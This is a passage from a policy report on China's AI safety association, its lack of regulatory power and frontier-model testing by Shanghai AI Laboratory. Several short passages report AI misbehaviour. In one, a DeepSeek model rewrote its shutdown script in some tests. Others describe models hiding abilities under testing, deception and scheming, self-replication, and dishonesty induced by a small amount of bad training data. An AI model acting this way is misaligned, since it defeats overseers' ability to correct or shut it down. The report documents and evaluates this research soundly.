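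Information that meets both criteria can go to everyone in the network. Thurnherr puts standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, and shared definitions of an "AI incident" in this group. She would decide case by case whether to share test results obtained after a model's release and detailed test methods, since a method for drawing out a dangerous ability can also teach someone how to use it. Results from before a model's release should generally stay with the institute that obtained them or go only to trusted allies. If they leaked, companies might stop cooperating and competitors might learn which lines of research were worth pursuing.

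Thurnherr was not writing about China, but her reasoning suggests that if China were a member, even a well-disposed British or American official would probably share only the first group of material with a Chinese partner. That would still be useful. A shared definition of an incident, for example, gives away no secrets and would help two countries report incidents to each other.

By the time of the Paris summit, the British and American institutes had jointly evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Geopolitechs reported that the Chinese delegation believed Washington was using the network to standardise model testing among Western countries, which would create a de facto regulatory system in which China had no say. Some Chinese experts worried that their country would respond by building a rival system, as had happened with the governance of data and the internet.

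China has probably not joined since. When the association described its international role in July 2026, in the account of the workshop, it mentioned neither membership of the network nor a joint test with a foreign institute, though it would have had good reason to publicize both. It promised instead to strengthen "exchanges and cooperation" with safety institutions around the world.

Foreign institutes have, however, dealt with individual Chinese organisations. By June 2025 the British institute had approached some of them, and Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Singapore belongs to the network, so members can do technical work with Chinese organisations. Singer and colleagues do not say that the association had a part in either contact. BAAI worked with Singapore in its own name, and it isn't obvious what the association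 would have added.

The network also became less attractive soon after the association was launched, as the American government lost interest in AI safety institutes. President Trump had cancelled his predecessor's main order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the founding director of the American institute resigned shortly afterwards. The United States had promised the network $11 million, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

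### The Entity List

In March 2025, a month after the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce created a more specific obstacle by adding BAAI to its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations it regards as a risk to American security or foreign policy. Sending a listed organisation goods, software or technical knowledge covered by American export rules requires a licence, which officials can refuse.

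The listing does not forbid Americans from talking to BAAI's researchers, and the rules generally don't cover published papers, so a panel discussion is fairly safe. A joint test is riskier, because the partners may need to exchange unpublished test questions, specialised software or access to a model. Lawyers would have to examine each item, which often puts institutions off. The American safety institute was founded inside the Department of Commerce, so its staff would have been seeking help from an organisation their own department had blacklisted.

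Only one of the association's eight founders is affected, and an American partner could in principle work with CAICT or Tsinghua instead. But the association has no staff of its own and no visible boundary between itself and its members, so a partner that sends it a confidential test method cannot easily be sure that BAAI will not receive a copy. A separate agency with its own offices and employees could offer that assurance more convincingly.

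Singer and colleagues also point to American fears of helping China with technology that has military uses, and to proposed laws against joint AI research. These would make cooperation difficult even if BAAI came off the list. Still, American delegation members attended the July 2026 workshop, which suggests the listing has not kept Americans away from the association's events.

### Summits and the World Internet Conference

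The next international AI summit after Paris was held in India in February 2026, with more than 100 countries, regions and international organisations represented. The association had presented itself in Paris a year earlier, but in India a vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, spoke for China at the plenary session. Chen presented Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and offered support for developing countries. Chen also held the meetings with other governments.

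Experts from Tsinghua also came, in a supporting role. Xue's institute there reports that its vice dean, Liang Zheng, served as the Chinese expert in one of the summit's working groups and made detailed recommendations on the final documents (I-AIIG, 2026). A colleague, Wang Jingyu, travelled with the Chinese delegation and joined a side event on the science of frontier AI safety. The institute's report of the trip does not mention the association. The institute publicised the association's launch and 2026 workshop, so this was probably not an oversight, and the association most likely took no part under its own name. Liang's work on the documents was closer to negotiation than anything the association is known to have done.

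The World Internet Conference offers a different comparison. In March 2026 its safety programme was planning a report on frontier AI risks, which came out in November as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led a large group of contributors from China and abroad. The report lists Zeng's affiliations as Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, neither of which was a founder of the association.

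Xue Lan and Wei Kai of CAICT contributed to the report, but the association is not listed as a contributing organisation. The listed organisations include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, MiniMax, the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management. The programme therefore brought Chinese companies and foreign safety specialists together on one project, something the association has not publicly done.

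The report also has more substance than the Paris initiative. It compared the readiness of 24 countries to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators, and found that most had institutions but were weaker at testing and verification. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents. For the gravest risks, the report recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and the option of shutting a system down. It stated that it did not represent any country's position, so it is an example of technical exchange rather than negotiation. Zeng's programme seems to have made more progress with such exchange than the association has.

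### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest new project in AI diplomacy is the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in July 2025 but gave no details or timetable. Its tentative goals were to promote joint innovation, narrow the gap between countries with and without access to AI, and coordinate governance. Twenty-nine countries founded it on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders, and reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

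None of those eight countries was an initial member of the network of safety institutes. China now has its own forum with a largely different membership, roughly as Chinese experts in Paris had feared. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the 2026 conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called the organisation a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She noted that China's earlier attempts to found such bodies had not been particularly successful, but thought this offer more attractive than most. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, cautioned a month after the founding that little was yet known about the organisation.

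Geopolitechs had predicted in September 2025 that the new body would replace the association as China's main institution for AI safety governance. Under this forecast, the internet regulator would concentrate on domestic rules, while the new body would speak for China and its allies abroad, including at the UN.

The forecast has not literally come true. Two days after the 29 countries signed, the association held its Shanghai workshop and again described itself as representing China. China also has a practical reason to keep both bodies. An organisation of 29 states cannot easily act as China's counterpart to the British institute, since it must also answer to members such as Brazil and Indonesia. The association can arrange for foreign laboratories to meet Chinese experts and compare test methods.

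Geopolitechs may still have been right that the organisation would matter more than the association, though five months is too short a time to judge. The organisation has governments as members, and China's leader attended the conference where they founded it, while the association had an evening workshop. If Beijing mainly wants to win over developing countries, the organisation will get most of the attention, and the association may be left with a specialised role in dealing with Western safety researchers.

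### Talks with Washington

When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this to Beijing treating AI talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship. The science ministry, the planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry had only supporting roles.

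A group of Chinese experts who could discuss model testing in English would have been useful in Geneva, and the association, launched nine months later, looks like a response to that need. But it has had no visible part in later talks. On 20 September 2026 Vice Premier He Lifeng led a Chinese delegation to New York to discuss trade and the economy with the U.S. Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions in a single sentence that the two sides also discussed AI.

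Xi visited Washington later that week. In a fact sheet published on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. China's State Council confirmed the dialogue and the channel the next day but used the term "AI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

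The commitments were modest. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Neither side agreed to slow anything down, as Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter article from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Before the meeting, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

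In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews. That agenda would suit the association well, since CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have expertise in both subjects. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The only person publicly identified as leading the Chinese side at the September talks is He, a vice premier responsible for trade negotiations.

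Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said both sides wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) compared these remarks with China's official record of the meeting and found the record short and not much more detailed.

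The association's experts may well be helping behind the scenes. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) describes seven years of unofficial discussions between Brookings and Tsinghua on AI and national security. Such talks let people try out ideas that officials can't yet propose. But these discussions started well before the association existed and can continue without it.

Asia Society argues that the two leaders' endorsement will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on agreements. The association could supply people to evaluate models and define thresholds, but it could not do the follow-up, because a promise by a Tsinghua professor does not bind a ministry.

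### A seat at the table or real concern

Beijing may have supported the association because it wanted to take part in other countries' discussions of AI standards. Another possible reason is that Chinese leaders have become worried about catastrophic risks and want help in dealing with them.

Singer and colleagues think the government's wish to take part was probably its main reason for supporting the association, and much of the association's design fits that view. Its founders launched it abroad, gave it a website in English and set up no testing programme in China. The government's wish to take part has continued since the launch. Lim (2026) argued in an October opinion article for Singapore's *Straits Times*, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, that Beijing wants an equal place in setting standards.

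Chinese officials have also openly dismissed some Western warnings. When the head of the American company Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI in September 2026, the foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering". A *New York Times* report from Beijing that month found that many Chinese people regard talk of an AI apocalypse as remote and Western, and that the authorities trust their own ability to shut down a system that misbehaves (republished in *The Straits Times* as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, 2026).

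Lee's explanation is more political. She thinks the party worries most about losing control of information and social order, and that it also wants businesses to adopt AI quickly. She cites a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that lists six categories of AI risk, starting with hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. Some people in Chinese institutions do worry about frontier risks, but Lee judges that they have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. If she is right, the association lets these people speak to foreign audiences but gives them little power within China.

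One reason to think the association reflects real concern about extreme risks is that its founders Yao and Xue were both warning about them before it existed, in scientific articles and joint statements with Western colleagues. It is hard to see what they would gain from pretending. But the officials who approved the project may have had quite different reasons.

Evidence about the leadership's views is growing as well. In April 2025 the Politburo's official summary of its study session on AI mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges". Zheng Nanning, the scientist who had briefed the Politburo for that session, told the Shanghai conference three months later that self-improving AI could move beyond human prediction and control. At the July 2026 conference, Xi himself spoke of "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*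 that this is his first known reference to that risk in connection with AI specifically.

On 16 November 2026, the party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that the Carnegie analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for slowing development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

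Arcesati is also cautious about Xi's speech. Chinese officials use "control" to mean several things, including political control and a preference for domestic technology, and she thinks it is unclear whether the leaders share the international safety community's worry about systems whose goals differ from ours. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the *Forum*, observes that officials began to take the safety of general-purpose models more seriously as Chinese models approached the frontier. This fits both readings, because a country with more powerful models has more to fear from them and more foreign customers to reassure.

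A government would talk about safety whether it wanted influence abroad or feared catastrophic risk, so statements alone can't show which motive is at work. A decision that required a sacrifice would be better evidence, such as holding back a leading Chinese model after a bad test result or sharing such a result with a foreign institute. The association has not publicly been involved in either. For now, the wish for influence abroad better explains why the government let the association be founded. The leadership's concern about catastrophic risk looks more real than it did in February 2025, but most of the evidence for it comes from the Politburo, Xi's speeches and the party press, not from any new task given to the association.

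## Whether the association has authority over developers

The association's leaders claim to represent China abroad, but they do not claim to direct companies in China. No known law or official document lets the association require anything of Chinese AI developers or penalise those that ignore it. The Chinese state has these powers, most of which belong to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

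### Five powers

An AI safety body might hold any of five powers, which range from blocking the release of a model to organising a meeting.

| Power | Does the association have it? | Who else has it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| License or block a release | No | CAC, for services offered to the public in China | 2023 rules on generative AI |
| Demand information | No | CAC and other regulators | 2023 rules on generative AI |
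| Write binding standards | No | TC260 drafts them and state standards agencies issue them | National standards system |
| Advise decision-makers | Informally | Ministry think tanks and expert committees | No known document, in the association's case |
| Convene | Yes | Many bodies | None needed |

CAC's powers over releases and information come from the interim measures on generative AI that it issued with six other agencies in July 2023. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, this process works much like a licence. Officials can inspect the service and ask how the company trained the model and on what data. If the company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, they can order it to suspend the service.

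The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. In a 2025 article in *Science*, a group of Chinese experts wrote that the country's rules exempt AI research and the open-sourcing of models. According to Concordia AI, the group included the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Both companies benefit from the exemption, but the drafters know the rules well.

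TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued guidelines on AI emergencies in September 2025. Under these, companies should report significant incidents to regulators, including cyberattacks and leaks of harmful content or personal data. The guidelines barely cover the risks of frontier models, and a worrying test result before release would probably not count as an incident.

Binding and non-binding standards are hard to separate in China. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but regulators can refer to it when they assess a service. Its American translators doubted that anyone could enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their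 models quickly.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies (republished by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A developer that needs CAC's approval for its chatbot therefore has good reason to follow the framework.

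Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had also started to build a benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models, to address problems such as data leaks and false answers.

The association's advisory power is less clear. Singer and colleagues write that the association advises the government, but no known document obliges officials to ask for its advice or respond to it, and there is no public list of its advice. The only one of the five powers it has clearly used is convening, which it did at its two events in Shanghai.

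### A dangerous model shortly before release

To see how these powers would work together, suppose a Chinese company already offers a new model on its website and plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) next week. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of the association, test the website version and find that it can guide an amateur through difficult steps in making a biological weapon.

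The laboratory would presumably tell the company first. It could also tell the association, though no known rule requires it to. The association could then bring together experts from its eight institutions, and Andrew Yao or another leader could ask the company to wait. If the company refused, the association could not punish it. It could take the matter to officials or publish a warning, though a warning might draw the model to the attention of the people it is worried about. CAICT and CCID could approach the industry ministry that oversees them, and Xue Lan could approach the State Council. Each of them could do this without the association, which would mainly add the weight of a joint opinion.

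CAC could act against the website by demanding information about the model, ordering the company to correct the problem, and suspending the service if the company refused. Its power over the weights is much less clear, because publishing a file for download is not obviously a service to the public, and the *Science* article interprets the rules as exempting it. CAC could still call the company and tell it to stop. A company that needs the regulator's goodwill for its other products would probably obey, even if CAC had no specific legal power over weights.

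Other ministries could warn the public, as they did in early 2026 when OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models carry out tasks on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China. Concordia AI reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged security risks on 5 February. The national cybersecurity emergency team followed in mid-March, and a week later the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted a guide to installing and using the program safely. The response was serious, but it took weeks and consisted of guidance on software people already had. If a model's weights could help someone make a weapon, officials would have to act before anyone downloaded them.

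No known Chinese rule sets a level of danger at which a developer must keep a model's weights private, names a body to judge whether a model has reached that level, or requires testers to report what they find. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for prompt measures against risks to human survival, but only as a general principle in a non-binding document. It also acknowledges that people can remove the safety mechanisms of open models and that developers cannot fix every copy.

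Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, also argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread, according to Concordia AI's summary of their paper. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that this could change quickly if capabilities improve suddenly. They propose sorting models into three tiers by capability and how far they might spread, with the top tier for models that would pose serious threats if misused.

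The government has not decided how far to close the gap. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change, as models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) was more cautious a month later, noting that Xi Jinping had used his Shanghai speech both to encourage open source and to call for AI to be secure and controllable.

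Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, headlined its October 2026 analysis of new export controls on AI "not the end of open weight", although the controls might seem to offer a legal basis for stopping a release, since published weights cross borders immediately.

For now, the decision to publish a model's weights would fall largely to the company that developed it. DeepSeek published a policy for these decisions on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model approved for DeepSeek's online service will need separate approval before the company publishes its weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. The first comparison matters because a model no stronger than what people can already download adds less new danger.

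DeepSeek's release policy refers to categories of red lines from a risk management framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of the association, wrote with Concordia AI. This reference by a leading Chinese developer is better evidence of influence than anything the association has done in its own name, but DeepSeek chose to use the categories and could drop them.

About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI reported that one of DeepSeek's models had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12 percent with them. The timing may suggest that outside testing prompted the policy, though a week is a short time to write and approve a 12-page document.

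### Britain and the United States also rely on consent

The British institute could not block the release either, because it is not a regulator. It could warn the company and the government. Ministers would then have to find another legal power or persuade the company to wait.

The American body is in much the same position. It belongs to a standards agency that does not regulate companies. When the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, its tasks included reaching voluntary agreements with developers. Congress has not passed a law that lets the body block a model or force a company to submit one for testing.

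The Chinese association differs from the British and American institutes, which also lack legal power over developers, mainly in its distance from the state. The institutes are government bodies, and their staff can take a finding straight to the officials they work for. A company that refuses to cooperate with them risks annoying a government that could later regulate it or stop buying from it. A Chinese company that refused to cooperate with the association would risk much less, unless a ministry took up the association's case. The foreign institutes have also obtained access to companies' models by agreement, which the association is not known to have done.

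In setting standards, TC260 resembles the American body more than the association does. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares TC260's framework with the American standards institute's voluntary guidance on AI risk. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States. Four months after the first version of the framework, TC260 published a draft plan for standards to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after publishing the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

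### Influence through the standards committee

The strongest argument that the association has influence at home is that people involved in it also work on these standards. On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a working group devoted to AI safety, which it had previously handled mainly in a group that also covered quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its four vice-chairs.

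At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results. Guests at the association's workshop in July discussed a similar subject, the mutual recognition of safety standards. If the group writes frontier risks into a national standard, Zhou will have done more to shape what companies must do than the association has in almost two years.

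But the posts belong to Zhou and Wei rather than to the association, and TC260 would probably have consulted their institutions anyway. The other vice-chairs are from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. They may care more about cyberattacks and public order than about the extreme risks in the association's Paris proposals. The group also drafts standards for others to approve. Concordia AI's account of the group's creation does not mention the association.

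One possible link is a "safety capability maturity model" that a speaker presented at the association's July workshop. A maturity model grades an organisation's practices on a scale, typically from improvised to systematic. This one would assess how well a developer manages safety, rather than whether a particular AI model is dangerous. On 4 April TC260 had listed "AI security capability maturity assessment" among its priorities for the year. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the two names could easily refer to the same project.

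However, no public source connects them. TC260 published its list three months before the workshop, so the committee did not get the idea there. Someone involved in the committee's work may have presented it to the association's foreign guests. In that case, the association would be a place to explain Chinese standards rather than a source of them. The resemblance may also be a coincidence, since maturity models are common in the field and TC260 was responsible for a national standard of this kind for data security in 2019.

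### The Politburo session of April 2025

Singer and colleagues see a possible sign of the association's influence in the Politburo's study session on AI, held two months after the association's launch. They cautiously suggest that the association's group may be influencing the leadership's thinking and preparing the ground for regulation.

The inference is reasonable, though limited. The session's official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and the association's Paris proposals had also included early warnings about dangerous systems.

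The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the association's leaders had access to officials before it existed. If their arguments reached the Politburo, they could have done so through that existing access. The leadership was also hearing about AI risk from other people. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the session, is from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of the association. A month earlier, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had warned that AI could open "Pandora's box".

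The shared language also does not prove that the association influenced the Politburo, because Chinese officials routinely speak of early warning and emergency response for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks. The case for the association's influence would be much stronger if the Politburo's summary had included warning thresholds, the association's most distinctive proposal in Paris, but it did not.

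Geopolitechs observed in September 2025 that the government had grown more cautious about AI rules and that much of the academic debate seemed to have little effect on policy. This is a good reason to doubt that a statement by Tsinghua professors will become law. It applies less to Wei, who works for a ministry's think tank, or to Zhou in his role at TC260, since both now help to draft standards. The association's leaders probably have some influence on Chinese policy, but there is no good evidence that the association has increased it.

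### No role in Framework 3.0 or the draft laws

The third version of TC260's framework, published on 14 September 2026 under CAC's guidance, would have been a natural place to start if the government wanted to give the association a role at home. The release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), does not name the association as a contributor. It names two bodies that helped to write the framework, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's own data and technology centre, and refers to the rest only as specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. Some of the association's members may be among them, since leading laboratories and universities contributed to the previous version.

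Many of the association's concerns appear in the framework. TC260 calls for research into common principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. It describes models that have refused to shut down or hidden their abilities when they detected a test. It also repeats the Politburo's language on monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word. Such language can therefore pass from the party's leaders to the standards committee without the association's help.

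Although international cooperation is the association's speciality, TC260 names a different body for it, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was then two months old. TC260 wants China to make full use of such "authoritative, open platforms".

In state broadcaster CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a domestic system in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out further checks and spot checks. Wang Zhiwei of CAC's data and technology centre said that China still needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Member institutions such as CAICT could do some of this work. The association would need its own staff to do it, and neither Li nor Wang suggested that it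 should.

The expert drafts of an AI law don't appear to give the association a role either. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have outlined a fourth version of their model law, which would require developers to monitor and assess extreme risks and take technical measures to prevent catastrophes. A group at the China University of Political Science and Law wants safety standards for frontier models, warning mechanisms and accountability for extreme risks. Concordia AI's summaries of both proposals list no task for the association. The drafts have no legal force, and it is unclear whether China will pass a general AI law.

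Liao and Zhang, the Tongji scholars, go further and propose a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center, where companies, safety experts and regulators would agree on common methods and standards for judging open models. Such a centre could have given a clear answer in the hypothetical case, but someone would also have needed the legal power to act on it. The association already brings together many of the experts the centre would need, but it has no regulators or companies as members.

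## Whether the association tests frontier models

The association has not published a safety evaluation of any AI model under its own name. Several of its members test models, and two of them, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, have done so repeatedly. But as far as outsiders can tell, they have mostly tested models that the public could already use and often download.

### What a testing role requires

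"Testing" covers a wide range of work, from a benchmark that a few students write for a conference to an inspection that holds up a launch. A body that wants to act as a check on frontier developers needs five things:

- Access before release: testers get the model while its developer can still fix it or hold it back.
- Tests of dangerous abilities: testers look for help with cyberattacks or weapons and for signs that a model would evade human control, as well as for offensive or false answers.
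- Independence: the developer does not choose the tests or edit the findings.
- Publication: outsiders can see which model did badly, and at what.
- A consequence: someone acts differently after a bad result, even if the only effect is a delay.

Early access and publication often conflict, because a company will more readily lend an unreleased model to testers who keep quiet about it. The consequence of a test also does not have to be legal, since neither the British nor the American institute can block a release.

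Early access matters especially in China, where many developers publish their models' weights and cannot recall them. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that testers should warn about an open model at a lower level of capability than they would for a closed one. The framework's contributors work at Concordia AI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), so at least one leading Chinese developer has endorsed this reasoning.

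### Promises of research

The closest the association has come to a testing programme of its own was its July 2026 workshop in Shanghai. In his opening remarks, Andrew Yao described a Tsinghua team's achievements in safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier models. Xu Wei, deputy director of Yao's institute for computer science, then gave a talk on safety benchmarking, and Xue Lan spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities.

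Automated evaluation uses software, often an AI model, for tasks such as writing test questions, running them and grading the answers. This could suit the association, which has no visible staff, because a small team can test many models quickly. But an AI grader can miss the same errors as the models it grades, so people still need to check a sample of its grading.

Yao wanted others to be able to reproduce evaluations, for which they would need the method, the model version and the scores. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University names no benchmark, model or result in its account of the evening. The association promised there to "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", a plan to study testing that does not commit anyone to testing a particular model. Any results Yao's team has published belong to Tsinghua.

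### Warning lines and red lines in Shanghai

Of the eight members, Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most developed programme for catastrophic risks. In July 2025 it published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report on 18 models. Concordia AI says its staff helped with the report, which applies the two organisations' joint risk management framework.

The laboratory's researchers began by working out how each type of risk could lead to disaster. They described the setting in which someone might use a model, the person or fault that would cause the harm, and the abilities the model would need. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, which a model crosses when it could do what a specific scenario leading towards that outcome requires of it.

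The two lines create green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development, release or both. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had suggested yellow and red lines at the World AI Conference in 2024, so the idea was established at the laboratory before the association's founders called for warning thresholds in Paris.

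Eight of the 18 models were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. The others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. No model crossed a red line, but the results varied considerably by type of risk. The laboratory updated its work on five of the seven risks in February 2026.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 | Updated in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | All models below the yellow line | Yes |
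| Biological and chemical weapons | Laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Yes |
| Deception and scheming | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models below the yellow line | Yes |
| Self-replication | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow | Yes |
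| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned | No |

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The self-replication tests examined whether a model acting as an agent could set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The laboratory also found that newer models tended to have worse safety scores for cyberattack, persuasion and collusion.

The result for biology and chemistry is the least reassuring. The researchers tested whether models could find errors in laboratory procedures, how much hazardous knowledge they had, and whether they refused improper requests. Good scores on such tests don't prove that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, because written tests leave out much of the practical work. The laboratory therefore said it needed more detailed study before making a firmer claim.

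The laboratory also gave each model a capability score, to see whether stronger models were riskier. It rescaled every benchmark so that the weakest model in the group scored 0 and the strongest scored 1. It then averaged the results for general skills such as coding and mathematics, averaged those for knowledge of the risk area, and gave the two averages equal weight. The score is therefore relative to the group, so adding one much stronger model would have lowered the others' scores.

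The technical quality of the work compares well with that of foreign efforts. AI Frontiers judged that the evaluations built on the best practice elsewhere. For tests in which a model acts as an agent, the laboratory used Inspect, free software that the British institute wrote and published. The laboratory, a founding member of the association, has thus benefited from the institute's work without any agreement between them.

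The laboratory's limited access to the models weakens its testing. It used the closed models through the same paid interfaces as any other customer and ran most of the open ones on its own computers. It considered only models that were available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen of the 18 had open weights, so if one of those turned out to be in the yellow zone, its developer could no longer carry out the controlled release that the framework prescribes, though the results could inform decisions about the next model.

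### The later editions

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the work in February with 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. DeepSeek was not included this time. The models were again chosen from those already available, with a cut-off of 31 January.

Expanding the set of simulated computer systems to 32 made the cyberattack tests harder. In a separate set of hacking exercises, models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult problems but failed those that required a long plan, and they rarely recovered from mistakes. These weaknesses matter when setting a warning line, because a model that cannot correct itself is much less dangerous on its own than its best single answer suggests, though it may still be useful to a skilled attacker who can correct its mistakes.

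Other experiments concerned how safety fails and what might repair it. A model could become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1 to 5 percent of the examples used for further training were bad. One form of training reduced the effect of manipulative arguments on models by as much as 62 percent. Reminding AI agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection. Unlike a pass or fail mark, these results can help developers change how they train a model.

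The laboratory published no update to its work on biological and chemical risks. The most worrying uncertainty of 2025 therefore remains unresolved, at least in public, while the models have become considerably more capable. The laboratory may have had other priorities or thought such results too sensitive to publish.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have since issued version 2.0 of the framework. Tse and colleagues adopt its red and yellow lines for open models and also consider how well society could withstand the harm. Their framework provides for risk analysis before a developer starts work on a model and both before and after release. If developers followed it, testing would come early enough, but they would do much of it themselves.

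The laboratory is independent of the companies whose models it tests, and it publishes its methods in detail. But it also builds models, including SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model it announced in the same week as the 2025 report, and it left them out of both lists. There is no sign that it hid anything, but an outside tester would be better placed to judge its models.

### CAICT's certificates

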